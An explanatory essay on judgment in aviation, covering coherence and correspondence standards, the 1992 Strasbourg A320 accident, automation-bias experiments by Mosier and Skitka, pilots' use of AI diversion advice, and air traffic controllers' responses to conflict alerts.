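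The compromise was a continuum from intuition to analysis, with most thinking mixing the two. Hammond called the middle "quasi-rationality", or common sense. A pilot might judge a storm intuitively from the clouds ahead, read a printed forecast analytically, and use common sense to choose a route. People also move along the continuum during a task. Earlier studies had classified a person's thinking over a whole task, but Hamm (1985), in *Moment by Moment Variation*, examined how it alternated from one moment to the next.

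Hammond (1988), in *J/DM in Dynamic Tasks*, proposed that the features of a task push people toward one end of the continuum. Some are surface features, such as whether a display uses pictures or numbers, and others concern the task's underlying structure. *Cognitive adaptation and its consequences (2000)* supports the claim about surface features. Participants who combined several cues to assess a threat thought more intuitively when the display used icons than when it used numbers.

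Intuitive judgments are often slightly wrong, while analytical ones are usually exact but occasionally far off. Suppose one pilot estimates descent rates by feel and is always wrong by 150 feet a minute. Another calculates them and is exactly right 99 times in 100, but once confuses two units and is wrong by 2,450 feet a minute. The calculating pilot has a much smaller average error (about 25 feet a minute against 150) but a larger root-mean-square error (245 against 150), because that measure penalises large mistakes more heavily. On an approach over mountains, root-mean-square error is closer to what matters.

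### Mosier's argument

In March 2009 the journal Judgment and Decision Making (2009) devoted a special issue to coherence and correspondence. In it, the psychologist Kathleen Mosier argued that automation had changed which standard pilots need to apply from moment to moment. Early airmail pilots followed railway tracks and avoided cloud, because they depended on what they could see. A modern crew can cross a continent without looking outside. Mosier's argument runs as follows:

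1. Cockpit instruments have become so reliable that their readings nearly equal the facts. In lens model terms, the correlation between such a cue and its criterion approaches 1.
2. Pilots will therefore judge accurately as long as the modes, settings and readings fit together. In cloud, they may have no other way to reach the facts.
3. Checking this fit takes analysis, because a number can mean different things in different modes, and the data that would expose a conflict may be on another display or hidden altogether.
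4. Designers nevertheless favour pictorial displays, which invite intuition. An artificial horizon shows a pair of wings instead of the angle of bank in degrees, and a collision display uses coloured zones.
5. Designers should therefore make inconsistency visible and help pilots recognise when a quick impression is not enough.

Consistency is the means to accuracy, which remains the goal. Mosier also calls the cockpit a hybrid environment because its precise electronic systems operate amid uncertainty from storms, other aircraft and ambiguous problems.

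### The Strasbourg accident

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 approached Strasbourg in darkness and cloud. The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992* (1993) records that the plane hit a mountain about 10.5 nautical miles from the runway, killing 87 of the 96 people aboard.

The captain had briefed an approach at an angle of 3.3°. The FAA case study *Airbus A320-111* explains how the crew could have commanded a much steeper one. A single window on the autopilot's control panel served two modes, and a push-button switched between them. "−3.3" meant a descent at 3.3° in flight-path-angle mode, while "−33" meant 3,300 feet a minute in vertical-speed mode.

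At 145 knots over the ground, an aircraft covers about 14,700 feet a minute, so on a 3.3° path it descends only about 850 feet a minute. The crew were probably flying faster, because they covered about 2.8 nautical miles in roughly the last 45 seconds. But even at 220 knots, an aircraft on that path would descend only about 1,300 feet a minute.

| | Intended approach | Probable setting |
|---|---|---|
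| Mode | Flight-path angle | Vertical speed |
| Number in the window | −3.3 | −33 |
| Descent rate at 145 knots | About 850 feet a minute | 3,300 feet a minute |
| Height lost over the last 2.8 nautical miles | About 980 feet | About 2,400 feet (as flown) |

On the intended path, the aircraft would have passed about 1,400 feet above the place where it crashed.

No one proved that the crew confused the modes, but the Commission of Investigation thought it quite probable that they had misunderstood the mode or set the wrong value, and very improbable that the control panel had malfunctioned. In either case, the crew failed to notice that the descent rate, the steep nose-down attitude and the rising speed did not fit a normal approach.

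Mosier uses the accident to show how cockpit information can seem coherent until someone analyses it. The window looked almost the same in both modes, so a crew who believed they were in flight-path-angle mode could glance at it and see what they expected. The autopilot was probably carrying out its setting correctly. If so, knowing exactly how often it did what pilots told it to do would not have helped. The crew needed to recognise that something was wrong in this particular case, which they could have done only by noticing that the readings didn't match their plan.

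The Commission of Investigation's findings suggest that inadequate checking mattered at least as much as the wrong kind of thinking. The crew had changed their approach late, the controller's guidance had not lined them up with the runway in time, and they suddenly had to turn, configure the aircraft and start down. Both pilots concentrated on their sideways position and left the vertical path to the autopilot. They barely spoke to each other, omitted many required call-outs and did not check height against distance. The Commission reported that the captain had 162 hours on the A320 and the co-pilot 61.

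The captain had caught such a problem before. Seven weeks earlier, in another A320, he had overridden the autopilot to flatten the descent after the rate grew to 5,000 feet a minute. At Strasbourg, about 30 seconds into the descent and roughly 15 seconds before impact, he remarked on the need to watch it.

The aircraft also had no ground proximity warning system, an alarm that sounds when an aircraft is in danger of hitting the ground. Air Inter had helped test early versions in the 1970s and rejected them because they gave many unnecessary alarms. Such an alarm could have shown the crew that they had misunderstood their situation. In 1988, a crew approaching Gatwick made a similar mode error, but the warning sounded and they climbed away.

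### Twelve pilots in the wrong mode

Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, recreated the suspected error in a simulator. Twelve airline pilots flew approaches in flight-path-angle mode, using ordinary instruments and a head-up display, which projects flight data onto glass in front of the pilot. On the fourth approach, an experimenter acting as co-pilot secretly selected vertical speed mode instead, and the aircraft began to descend at 3,200 feet a minute.

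| Pilots | What they did |
|---|---|
| 1 | Noticed the nose drop at once and asked for the correct mode |
| 1 | Took manual control after losing about 1,500 feet |
| 6 | Took manual control after losing about 2,800 feet, when about 500 feet above the ground |
| 4 | Took no action before the aircraft hit the ground |

Every pilot commented on the high descent rate and was confused or worried by what the aircraft was doing. Noticing the inconsistency was easier than resolving it. Some pilots asked for speed brakes or a shallower angle, which made sense only if the autopilot was still in the mode they had requested. Others held back because they thought the steep descent might be necessary to follow the path. They tried to make the readings coherent by reinterpreting them instead of questioning the mode.

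Only two pilots noticed the labels that identified the mode, both after taking control. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) cites Boeing research in which pilots missed 30–40% of changes to such labels, even though a green box briefly highlighted each change. Pilots can't compare a mode with a descent rate if they haven't noticed the mode.

The experiment probably overstates the danger in some respects, because the pilots had never flown an A320 or used a head-up display and could not count on a real co-pilot to catch the error. Johnson and Pritchett expected a two-person crew to recognise it sooner. But unlike the Strasbourg crew, the pilots were not distracted by having to line up with the runway.

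### Agreement among wrong readings

Readings can be consistent and still be wrong. If both pilots enter an air pressure that is 10 hectopascals too high, their altimeters will agree and the autopilot will hold the height they show, but the aircraft will be about 270 feet lower than that. Comparing the two altimeters won't reveal the error, because both have the same wrong setting. A radio altimeter, which measures the distance to the ground directly, could show it.

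Agreement between sources is useful evidence only to the extent that they can fail separately. If two independent instruments each give a wrong reading once in 1,000 flights, both will be wrong on about one flight in a million. If they share a sensor that fails once in 1,000 flights, both will be wrong on one flight in 1,000, and their agreement adds no evidence that the reading is correct.

Cockpit indicators can agree because they share an error, and Mosier's first premise only partly allows for this. The premise is that the validity of cockpit information approaches 100% if all the relevant indicators are consistent. She also warns that a technically coherent landing is no use if a truck has stalled on the runway. Pilots need to compare electronic information with the world outside, including low-tech signs such as smoke and unusual sounds.

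Electronic readings, even precise ones, can also be less dependable than her premise assumes. The Commission of Investigation reports that in September 1992 engineers found an A320 control panel that corrupted a target value while sending it to the autopilot computer. Investigators also found that mountains around Strasbourg reflected the signal from a navigation beacon, which could make cockpit indications fluctuate. They found no evidence that either problem had caused the accident.

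The checks also rely on approximations. One pilot in Johnson and Pritchett's study compared the descent rate with five times the ground speed. For a 3° path at 145 knots, this rule gives 725 feet a minute, but the exact figure is about 770. The rule is accurate enough to reveal a 3,200-foot error but not a small one. Other pilots thought that anything above about 1,000 feet a minute was too fast near the ground.

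A high descent rate may also be deliberate. *Airbus' Inappropriate V/S Target during Autoflight Mode Reversion* describes a crew who were too high on their approach and selected a descent of 2,600 feet a minute. A similar rate could indicate a mode error to another crew. To judge coherence, a pilot or a warning system therefore has to know the crew's intention as well as the readings. Even a descent that fits the crew's intention may be unsafe.

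The other contributors to the 2009 issue also disagreed about how closely the two standards are linked. As Dunwoody recounts, Konstantinos Katsikopoulos argued that making engineering decisions more coherent need not make them more accurate. Thomas Tape similarly pointed out that doctors continue to use treatments that make theoretical sense despite evidence that they don't work. These arguments are compatible with Mosier's if coherence improves accuracy only when the information is reliable. Engineers have worked to make cockpit information reliable, whereas a medical theory may be consistent but rest on a false assumption.

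### Whether the remedy is more analysis

Mosier's advice to make inconsistency visible is easier to defend than her view that checking consistency requires analysis. The one pilot who corrected the mode immediately had noticed the nose drop on the head-up display, which is a pictorial cue. Experts can sometimes recognise a mismatch at a glance because they know what a normal approach looks like. But the other eleven pilots had the same picture, so it did not guarantee an immediate correction.

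In *Second Direct Comparison* (Hammond, Hamm and colleagues, 1984), highway engineers often judged more accurately by intuition, or by a mixture of intuition and analysis, than by analysis alone. Analysis occasionally produced large errors, but these did not fully explain the difference. Accuracy depended partly on whether the engineers' way of thinking suited the task. This supports Mosier's concern about mismatched displays, but it also means that encouraging analysis won't always help.

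Mosier accepts that pilots have to alternate between analysis and intuition. During a landing, a pilot may check the instruments analytically and then look outside to see whether everything looks right. But she is wary of pilots reading the instruments by intuition, even experts, because experience can lead them to see what they expect. Some pilots in her simulator studies remembered warning signs that had never appeared. Analysis can also fail, because one small mistake can ruin a long chain of correct steps. Mosier leaves open how to encourage enough analysis without overloading the crew. In her research, time pressure made pilots' diagnoses less coherent.

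The Commission of Investigation into the Strasbourg accident drew almost the opposite lesson about pictorial displays. It criticised the small text labels for autopilot modes because they required "high-level cognitive decoding", and crews could absorb a wrong picture at a glance. It also noted that the navigation display showed the aircraft's sideways position on a map but had no similar picture of its height above the terrain. It recommended studying displays that would show the vertical path, high ground and safe altitudes.

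These recommendations need not conflict with Mosier's if designers build the comparison into the pictorial display. The display could draw the aircraft's intended path beside its actual path. The designer would have done the analysis in advance, and the pilot would only need to notice when the two paths diverge. Johnson and Pritchett similarly suggested showing the autopilot's target and the aircraft's actual state on the same display. If a display shows only the present state, the pilot has to remember what that state should be.

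After the accident, manufacturers made a simpler change to the control panel, adding two zeros in vertical-speed mode so that "−33" became "−3300". A pilot expecting "−3.3" can now see that something is wrong without working out what the number means. This suggests that designers should sometimes aim to make analysis unnecessary.

### When the normal relations break down

In 1989, a United Airlines DC-10 lost all three of the hydraulic systems that moved its control surfaces, so the crew could no longer steer with the control column. They varied the power of the two working engines, watched how the aircraft responded and adjusted again. They reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, but the aircraft crashed on landing. More than 180 of the 296 people aboard survived.

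In Mosier's view, the failure destroyed the coherence of the system, so the crew had to judge intuitively what the aircraft was doing. Normally a pilot can compare a control movement with its expected effect. With the hydraulics gone, the two had no established relation, and no procedure specified how much engine power would produce a given turn, so the crew had to learn this from the aircraft's response.

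The crew could still use coherence to diagnose the fault, because the empty hydraulic systems were consistent with the useless controls. But a consistent diagnosis no longer gave them a reliable way to fly the plane. They could judge each adjustment only by its result, so correspondence became their working standard as well as their goal.

This case limits Mosier's argument without refuting it. Checking consistency is a good strategy while the system works as its designers intended, but pilots must also recognise when it no longer does. They may then need the manual skills and physical judgment that automation usually makes less important.

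### What an accuracy score misses

Achievement, the correlation between judgments and the criterion, measures only correspondence. An operator who reaches the right answers from an inconsistent understanding of the situation can therefore still score perfectly.

Suppose an aircraft is five nautical miles from the runway, on a path that descends 350 feet per mile. The pilot misreads the distance as six miles, and the pilot's altimeter reads 350 feet too high. The errors cancel, so the pilot correctly judges that the aircraft is on the path. But the pilot's distance doesn't match the map, and the pilot's height doesn't match the co-pilot's altimeter. An analyst who scored only the final judgment would count it as correct. If the pilot made only one of these errors on the next approach, the judgment would be off by 350 feet.

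The pilot in Johnson and Pritchett's experiment who took control after 1,500 feet is a less artificial example. This pilot correctly judged that the descent was dangerous but had not identified that the autopilot was in the wrong mode. Taking control was enough to save the aircraft, but a pilot who switched the autopilot back on without checking the mode could repeat the problem.

Rare errors make accuracy scores even less informative. Suppose the autopilot is in an unexpected mode on one approach in 1,000, and a pilot always assumes it is in the usual one. In the studies that Karelaia and Hogarth pooled, each person made an average of 88 judgments. Over 88 approaches, the pilot would have a 92% chance of never encountering the unexpected mode. The pilot's achievement could then equal that of someone who checked the mode every time.

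The lens model's measure of consistency, R_s, doesn't solve this problem because it shows only whether a person combines the cues in the same way from case to case. A pilot who always reads "−33" as 3.3° could have a perfect R_s while holding a belief that conflicts with the mode. Dunwoody proposes separating consistency within one person from consistency with shared standards, such as the rules of probability. Coherence in the cockpit also requires the pilot's beliefs to fit the settings and readings.

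A linear regression gives each cue a single weight, so it would also misrepresent the number in the window unless the analyst added the combination of mode and number as a separate predictor.

An experimenter could measure coherence directly by stopping the simulation and asking pilots which mode is active, what the autopilot will do next and which readings support their answers. The experimenter could also plant conflicts among the instruments and compare how often pilots report a conflict when there is one and when there isn't. From those two rates, the experimenter could calculate d′, the signal detection measure of how well pilots tell inconsistent readings from consistent ones. This would distinguish pilots who notice real conflicts from those who report conflicts whether or not they exist.

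Researchers would still need to measure accuracy. Dunwoody notes that Victoria Shaffer and Lukas Hulsey found the opposite imbalance in research on decision aids for patients, where most evaluations measured coherence (consistency) and too few measured correspondence (accuracy). A pilot's account can also be consistent with every instrument and still be wrong because the instruments share a faulty sensor.

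Dunwoody would add a third standard, pragmatism, by which a judgment is good if it helps people achieve their goals. By this standard, a pilot who abandons an approach because of an unexplained mismatch may have judged well, even if the aircraft was safe and nobody ever explains it. As with a collision alarm, an unnecessary manoeuvre does far less harm than a missed danger.

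## Flight-simulator experiments on automation bias

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka spent years studying people who could have checked an automated aid but didn't. They called this automation bias, which means using the aid's output instead of looking for and weighing other information. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses an event because the aid did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows the aid when other information shows that it is wrong.

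Automation bias overlaps with complacency, which is poor monitoring of an automated system. A pilot who stops looking at the fuel gauges because the computer normally reports low fuel is complacent, and will make an omission error if the computer fails to report it. But a pilot can make a commission error without being complacent, by looking at the gauges, seeing that they contradict the computer and believing the computer anyway.

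The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. That definition fits the second pilot better than the first, who has no contradictory information to discount. The remedy also differs, because the first pilot needs to look at the gauges and the second needs a better idea of which source to believe.

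### A false fire warning

*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) outlines two experiments on automation bias, one with students and one with commercial pilots. The pilots were used to cockpits with electronic displays and flew simulated flights on which some of the automation failed.

Aviation Today reports that the pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The researchers programmed the warning system to give a false engine fire warning. They reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available.

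Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. But in a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Checking other indicators can be decisive even when a warning is usually right. Suppose 90 of every 100 fire messages are real. A real fire sets off at least one other indicator 99% of the time, and after a false message all the others stay normal 95% of the time. The other indicators will then all be normal after about 10.4 of every 100 messages, and only 0.9 of those messages will be real. For a pilot who finds them all normal, the chance of a fire falls from 90% to about 9%.

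When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they were also likely to "remember" cues they expected with the event but that had not been present. These false memories make it harder to learn from the mistake, because a pilot who remembers a second sign of fire has no reason to think the decision rested on one message. Because of them, researchers also can't rely on pilots' accounts to find out what the pilots checked.

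Pritchett and Hansman's pilots often relied too little on collision alarms, perhaps because they were already forming their own judgment from a traffic display. Pilots who receive an unexpected fire message have no judgment of their own to compare it with until they look for other evidence.

All the pilots in the fire experiment had the automated warning, so their behaviour doesn't show what they would have done without it. Aviation Today also describes a comparison by other researchers, in which 75% of crews whose equipment automatically sensed the aircraft's condition shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots who used paper checklists.

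### Students with and without an aid

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, describes a more complete comparison, which she, Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. They had 80 students do a simplified flying task, half of them with an automated aid.

Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. The student had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. The eight trials, each about eight minutes long, included 100 such events. The aid displayed a message about each event and recommended a response.

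The researchers told the students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid gave no message for six events, and for another six it recommended a response that the gauges or map contradicted. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong recommendations. Only one student followed none of the six, and almost a quarter followed all of them.

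On the other 88 events the aid was right, and it helped. The table puts the gains and losses together.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the right response | 88 | 71.9 | 83.0 | +11.2 |
| Gave no message | 6 | 5.8 | 3.6 | −2.3 |
| Recommended a wrong response | 6 | 6.0 | 2.1 | −3.9 |
| All events | 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 | +5.0 |

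The 6.0 is the unaided students' total minus their other scores. They scored full marks on these events presumably because they had no wrong recommendation to follow.

The aid therefore prevented about eleven errors and caused about six, so the students were better off with it unless the errors it caused were more than 1.8 times as harmful as the ones it prevented. If the students had made errors at the same rates but the aid had failed on about one event in five instead of one in eight, it would have caused as many errors as it prevented. If it had failed on only one in 100, it would have added about 12 correct responses, provided that the students stayed as alert as they were.

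On the six events where the aid gave no message, the researchers counted any response as a success, because pressing even a wrong button showed that the student had noticed the event. On the 88 ordinary events, they counted only the right response. This difference in scoring may be why the unaided students did so much better on the six events than on the 88, and it makes the total less exact than it looks.

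The students with the aid averaged 88.7, almost the same as the 88 they would have scored by always following its recommendations. If they had kept their score on the 88 ordinary events and matched the unaided students on the other twelve, they would have scored about 95.

The students with the aid were no better at tracking the target with the joystick than those without it, and they reported making just as much effort. If not checking the gauges saved them any attention, they don't seem to have used it to improve their tracking.

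### Low trust and high reliance

The students accepted most of the aid's wrong recommendations even though they underestimated its reliability. The aid announced 94% of events, but on average they estimated 81%. They also estimated that about 82% of its recommendations were right, when the true figure was again 94%. By Lee and See's definition they trusted the aid too little, so a belief that it was nearly perfect does not explain why they followed it.

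The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs. Accurate expectations would have raised these students' opinion of the aid, which might have made them check it even less. They already knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges couldn't, but they lacked the habit of looking at the gauges before pressing the button.

Two other attitudes were more closely related to the errors. Students who believed the aid made them more accurate, or that it let them hand over responsibility for the task, made more errors of both kinds, with correlations from 0.44 to 0.66. The researchers measured these attitudes at the end, so students who had depended most on the aid may have been describing what they had just done.

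Students who thought the aid failed more often made fewer errors. One passage in Skitka's report describes this as people who found the aid most reliable making the fewest errors, but the measure was the estimated percentage of failures, so the result shows the opposite. Cause and effect are again unclear, because suspicion may have led some students to check the aid, or students who checked may have discovered more of its failures.

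### Not looking or not believing

Skitka wanted to know whether people made commission errors because they never looked at the gauges or because they looked and believed the aid instead. To find out, she gave 70 students a written problem in which they could not overlook the conflict between the gauges and the aid.

The students imagined that they were piloting a twin-engine aircraft when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The flight computer indicated that engine 1 was on fire and recommended turning it off. The gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student made 18 choices between the two engines. For each choice, Skitka told them how reliable the computer and the gauges were (50% or higher) and whether the nearest airport was close or far.

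On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the students averaged 0.01. When one source was more reliable, most students followed it, whether it was the computer or the gauges. The distance to the airport made no difference, which was sensible because a longer distance makes a mistake more dangerous but doesn't change which engine is more likely to be on fire.

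Individual students did lean toward the computer or the gauges, with the most common averages at about −0.33 and +0.33. This apparent bias may have been harmless, because it could have come entirely from choices where the two sources were equally reliable. The computer was more reliable in six of the 18 choices, the gauges in six, and neither in the other six. Someone who always followed the more reliable source and chose the computer in every tie would follow the computer 12 times and the gauges six times, for an average of +0.33.

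Skitka concluded that commission errors happen mainly because people don't check the gauges. When students saw both the gauges and the computer's advice and knew how reliable each was, they showed no general preference for the computer. Their choices followed the relative accuracy of the two, which is some of the clearest evidence of calibrated reliance in the research on automation bias.

The evidence for this conclusion is indirect. The students read about a conflict at their own pace, with the reliability of each source stated beside it, and did not have to find the relevant gauge while flying. People in a cockpit may also look at a gauge without taking in what it shows, and a written problem cannot test for this.

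A preference for action might also explain some commission errors. In the flying task, the aid's wrong recommendations were always to act, while the gauges usually indicated that students should do nothing or take a different action. An unsure student might have pressed the button to be safe. The engine problem could not test this explanation, because both sources indicated that an engine should be shut down.

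### Accountability, crews, prompts and training

If people fail to check because checking takes effort, holding them responsible for the result might make them try harder. In the experiment with commercial pilots, varying how accountable they were for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues' 1996 summary describes the same pattern among students.

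An airline cannot assume that making its crews feel accountable would bring the same benefit. Careful pilots may both check more and feel more responsible, and pilots who caught the errors may have felt more in charge afterwards than those who missed them.

The lack of a significant effect is only weak evidence that accountability does nothing. Suppose making pilots accountable lowered the share who follow a false warning from 80% to 60%. With one such warning per pilot, an experiment would need about 80 pilots in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Pritchett and Hansman's collision-alarm experiment had 18 pilots in total.

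Skitka's report also describes a test of several remedies with 144 students, of whom 48 did the flying task alone and 96 did it in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons. The other helped watch for events while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. For half the participants, the word "Verify" appeared with every recommendation.

The participants also received one of three kinds of training. The researchers told one group that they could check the aid's recommendations against the gauges and map, and told a second group that they had to. They told the third group to check every recommendation, and also taught them about the omission and commission errors that people tend to make with decision aids and how to avoid them.

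On average, participants made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of a possible six of each. Neither working in pairs nor the word "Verify" significantly affected either kind of error. The training affected only commission errors.

| Training | Average commission errors out of 6 | Wrong recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|
| Told that they could check | 3.84 | 64% |
| Told that they must check | 3.31 | 55% |
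| Told about both errors and that they must check | 2.59 | 43% |

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also reported, in their comparison of crews and individuals published in 2000, that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

To avoid a commission error, a student has to check a gauge when the aid recommends pressing its button. When the aid fails to announce an event, nothing shows the student where or when to look, so the student can avoid an omission error only by watching every gauge all the time. A student who has learned about omission errors may intend to do this and still drift back to waiting for the aid.

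The word "Verify" was similarly weak because it appeared with both correct and incorrect recommendations. It could not help participants decide which ones to check, and they could soon learn to ignore it.

More surprisingly, pairs missed far more unannounced events than expected. If one person misses 31% of these events, two people who watch independently and equally well should both miss only about 10%. The co-pilots' arithmetic may have distracted them, but the partners may have relied on each other as well as on the aid. Skitka cites research on social loafing, the tendency of people to make less effort in a group than alone. In one study, groups of three made more than twice as many errors as individuals when watching for brief flashes on a screen.

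Unlike pairs of students, professional crews practise dividing their work and checking each other. Mosier and Skitka's group also ran a simulator experiment with two-pilot crews and found that automation bias remained a problem. But the experiment included no pilots flying alone, so it doesn't show whether having a second pilot reduced the bias.

The students who received the most effective training still followed 43% of the wrong recommendations. The report also doesn't compare how well the three groups handled the correct ones. In principle, checking accurate gauges should lead a student to reject only wrong recommendations. But if the training had made students slower or more reluctant to act on any recommendation, they would have made more errors when the aid was right, as people did when Buçinca and colleagues made them think before seeing an AI's advice.

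### Time pressure and conflicting information

In the student experiments, people could find the contradictory evidence by glancing at another part of the screen. A pilot diagnosing a fault often has to search for such evidence, sometimes with little time. In *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, Mosier, Sethi and colleagues (2007) gave 93 regional airline pilots six scenarios. The pilots chose what information to look at, then reached a diagnosis and decided what to do.

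Under time pressure, the pilots looked at less information and made less accurate diagnoses. Both effects were strong, and they were stronger when some of the information conflicted. This is dangerous because conflicting information should lead a pilot to search further.

The pilots' confidence had no relation to their accuracy, and those who had looked at less information were more confident. Someone who stops after two consistent readings may well feel surer than someone who finds a third that conflicts with them. A pilot who relies on his confidence to decide whether to keep checking will then tend to stop too soon. Similarly, many of Sieck and Arkes's students left their equation unopened because they overrated their own judgment.

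Pilots' search, accuracy and other measures did not differ when the first piece of information came from an automated system, contrary to what Mosier and colleagues had expected. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people treat automated information as specially authoritative, but it fits Skitka's results with the engine problem. A crew may commit to whatever explanation comes first, which in a modern cockpit often comes from a computer.

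If so, automation bias is partly an ordinary tendency to stop searching early, and automation makes it more common by supplying an answer quickly. The 1999 experiment still shows that having an aid matters. The students without one had no ready answer to accept, and they noticed nearly all the events that the other students missed.

Mosier and colleagues recommend training pilots to compare all the relevant information as a standard procedure, and designing displays that encourage a thorough search. They did not work out how much searching would have been best in the time available. A pilot with one minute should check fewer indicators than a pilot with ten minutes, even if this lowers accuracy. The results therefore show that time pressure is harmful, but they don't establish that pilots responded to it badly.

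### Pilots and AI advice

The warning systems in the 1990s experiments announced faults or recommended fixed responses. Researchers have more recently studied AI that helps pilots with open-ended decisions, such as where to land when the planned destination becomes unsuitable.

*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) examined AI support for these diversions. When the support centred on recommended airports, pilots had difficulty thinking beyond the system's limits, which led to more over-reliance. The paper describes the difference as one between forward and backward reasoning. A pilot who reasons forward starts from the situation and works toward an option, while one who reasons backward starts from the system's recommendation and looks for reasons to accept or reject it.

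An alternative is continuous support, which helps pilots keep track of their options throughout the flight. It encouraged forward reasoning. But after an abrupt change from normal flight to an abnormal situation, when an independent judgment would have been most valuable, pilots tended to go back to starting from the recommendation.

Recommendations were still useful when a pilot already had a preferred option, because they either confirmed it or challenged it and prompted further thought. Recommendations could also bring up good options that a pilot might have missed, but the time spent reviewing them cancelled out this gain. The pilots disagreed strongly about whether to have recommendations at all.

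In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants followed manoeuvre advice from an aid called Caskade 75.3% of the time when the advice was right and 56.6% of the time when it recommended the worse manoeuvre. They were therefore not following the aid blindly, but they still accepted more than half of its mistakes.

In that experiment, participants rejected wrong advice about 1.8 times as often as right advice. If each decision was a choice between two manoeuvres, rejecting advice in this ratio would make them more accurate than accepting all of it only if the aid was right less than about 64% of the time. Showing participants more about how the aid worked did not help them catch its errors. They accepted 60.6% of the wrong advice with the additional information and 51.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

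### How much checking is enough

The students who followed wrong recommendations made errors by the researchers' standard, since the gauges were always right, but these errors don't show that the students checked the gauges too seldom. Of the aid's 94 recommendations, 6 were wrong, so a student who checked every one would have caught an error about once in 16 checks. Checking every recommendation is worthwhile only if the harm from one error outweighs the effort of 16 checks. Pressing a wrong button in a laboratory has no real consequences, and the researchers did not set any.

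Skitka and Mosier's experiments also provide little evidence about whether people rely more on more accurate aids. Skitka and Mosier compared aids of different quality only in the engine problem and two similar written problems, about a car and a nuclear power plant. A group that follows 65% of the wrong recommendations from a 94% reliable aid might follow fewer from an 80% reliable one, which would be evidence of calibration, or might follow just as many. The student experiments do show that an aid can cause people to miss failures they could have caught.

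One reply is that rare failures are the ones that matter in flight. Automation handles routine events well, so much of a crew's value comes from catching the exceptions, and a single error can kill hundreds of people. By this argument, experimenters are right to judge pilots on the few events where the automation fails rather than on an average over many successful ones.

The reply is convincing for a false fire warning. Fire messages are rare, and checking a few other indicators takes seconds. Even if only one message in 1,000 were false and each check took ten seconds, pilots would spend less than three hours checking, spread over many careers, for each unnecessary shutdown they prevented. Shutting down a healthy engine is dangerous enough to justify that time. The pilots' questionnaire answers imply that they agreed.

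It is less convincing for omission errors, because nothing tells the pilot when to check. Suppose that once in 10,000 hours of flight an instrument has a fault that the computer fails to announce, and a pilot looks at the instrument for five seconds every five minutes. The pilot spends one minute of every hour on it, or about 167 hours for each fault found. That may be reasonable for one vital instrument, but 50 of them would take up 50 minutes of every hour and leave 10 for everything else.

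A pilot therefore has to leave some things unchecked and will occasionally miss a fault, even if he divides his attention as well as possible. To find out whether pilots check too little, an experimenter would have to vary how often the aid fails and how serious each failure is, and record both where pilots look and which faults they miss. Well-calibrated pilots would look more often at the instruments whose unannounced faults were more frequent or more dangerous, even on flights where nothing went wrong.

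## What happens in service: records, incident reports and accidents

Experimenters decide how often an aid fails and how serious each failure is, whereas operators at work get whatever mixture of good and bad alerts the system produces. Many have had years to get used to it. Radar and voice recordings show how operators respond to alerts. Incident and accident reports contain more about why they respond that way, but cover a much less typical set of events.

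### Controllers and their alerts

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) commissioned a study after several incidents in which air traffic controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts. The study, *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), compared computer records with voice recordings for 607 conflict alerts and 178 altitude warnings from 5 en-route facilities and 17 terminal facilities, which handle traffic near airports. Conflict alerts warn that two aircraft are about to come too close, and altitude warnings warn that an aircraft may be too low.

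| | Conflict alerts | Altitude warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts with no response, en route | 62% | 91% |
| Alerts with no response, terminal | 44% | 61% |
| Responses that came before the alert | 67% | 68% |

This need not be under-reliance, because controllers often see a problem coming and deal with it before the alert sounds. About a third of the conflict alerts ended so quickly that either the controller had already acted or the problem had resolved itself. Controllers also have information that the system may lack. If an aircraft is climbing toward an altitude 1,000 feet below another aircraft, a system that simply extends the climb will predict a conflict, even though the controller has already told the pilot where to level off. A controller who checks the radar and rightly decides to do nothing has also used the alert, but the recordings would show no response.

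When danger is rare, ignoring most alerts can be the best policy. In the earlier example, where only 5% of cases were targets, the ideal operator acted on 41 of 140 alarms.

Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that 81–87% of conflict alerts and 87–97% of altitude warnings were nuisances, meaning they met the system's criteria but gave controllers no useful information. This estimate seems to be based on how controllers responded. They responded to 38% of en-route conflict alerts, and about a third of those responses came after the alert. The alert could therefore have prompted a response in only about 13% of cases, and the remaining 87% matches the top of the range for conflict alerts. If an alert counts as useless whenever a controller ignores it, the estimate can't show that controllers were right to ignore it. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (2008), a later paper by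 the same researchers, gives a lower figure of 62%, the share of en-route conflict alerts that received no response at all.

The outcomes are better evidence. None of the unanswered alerts ended in an operational error, the FAA's term for a controller's failure to keep aircraft far enough apart. But the sample may have included as few as about 370 unanswered alerts, and zero errors in 370 cases is compatible with a true rate as high as 0.8%.

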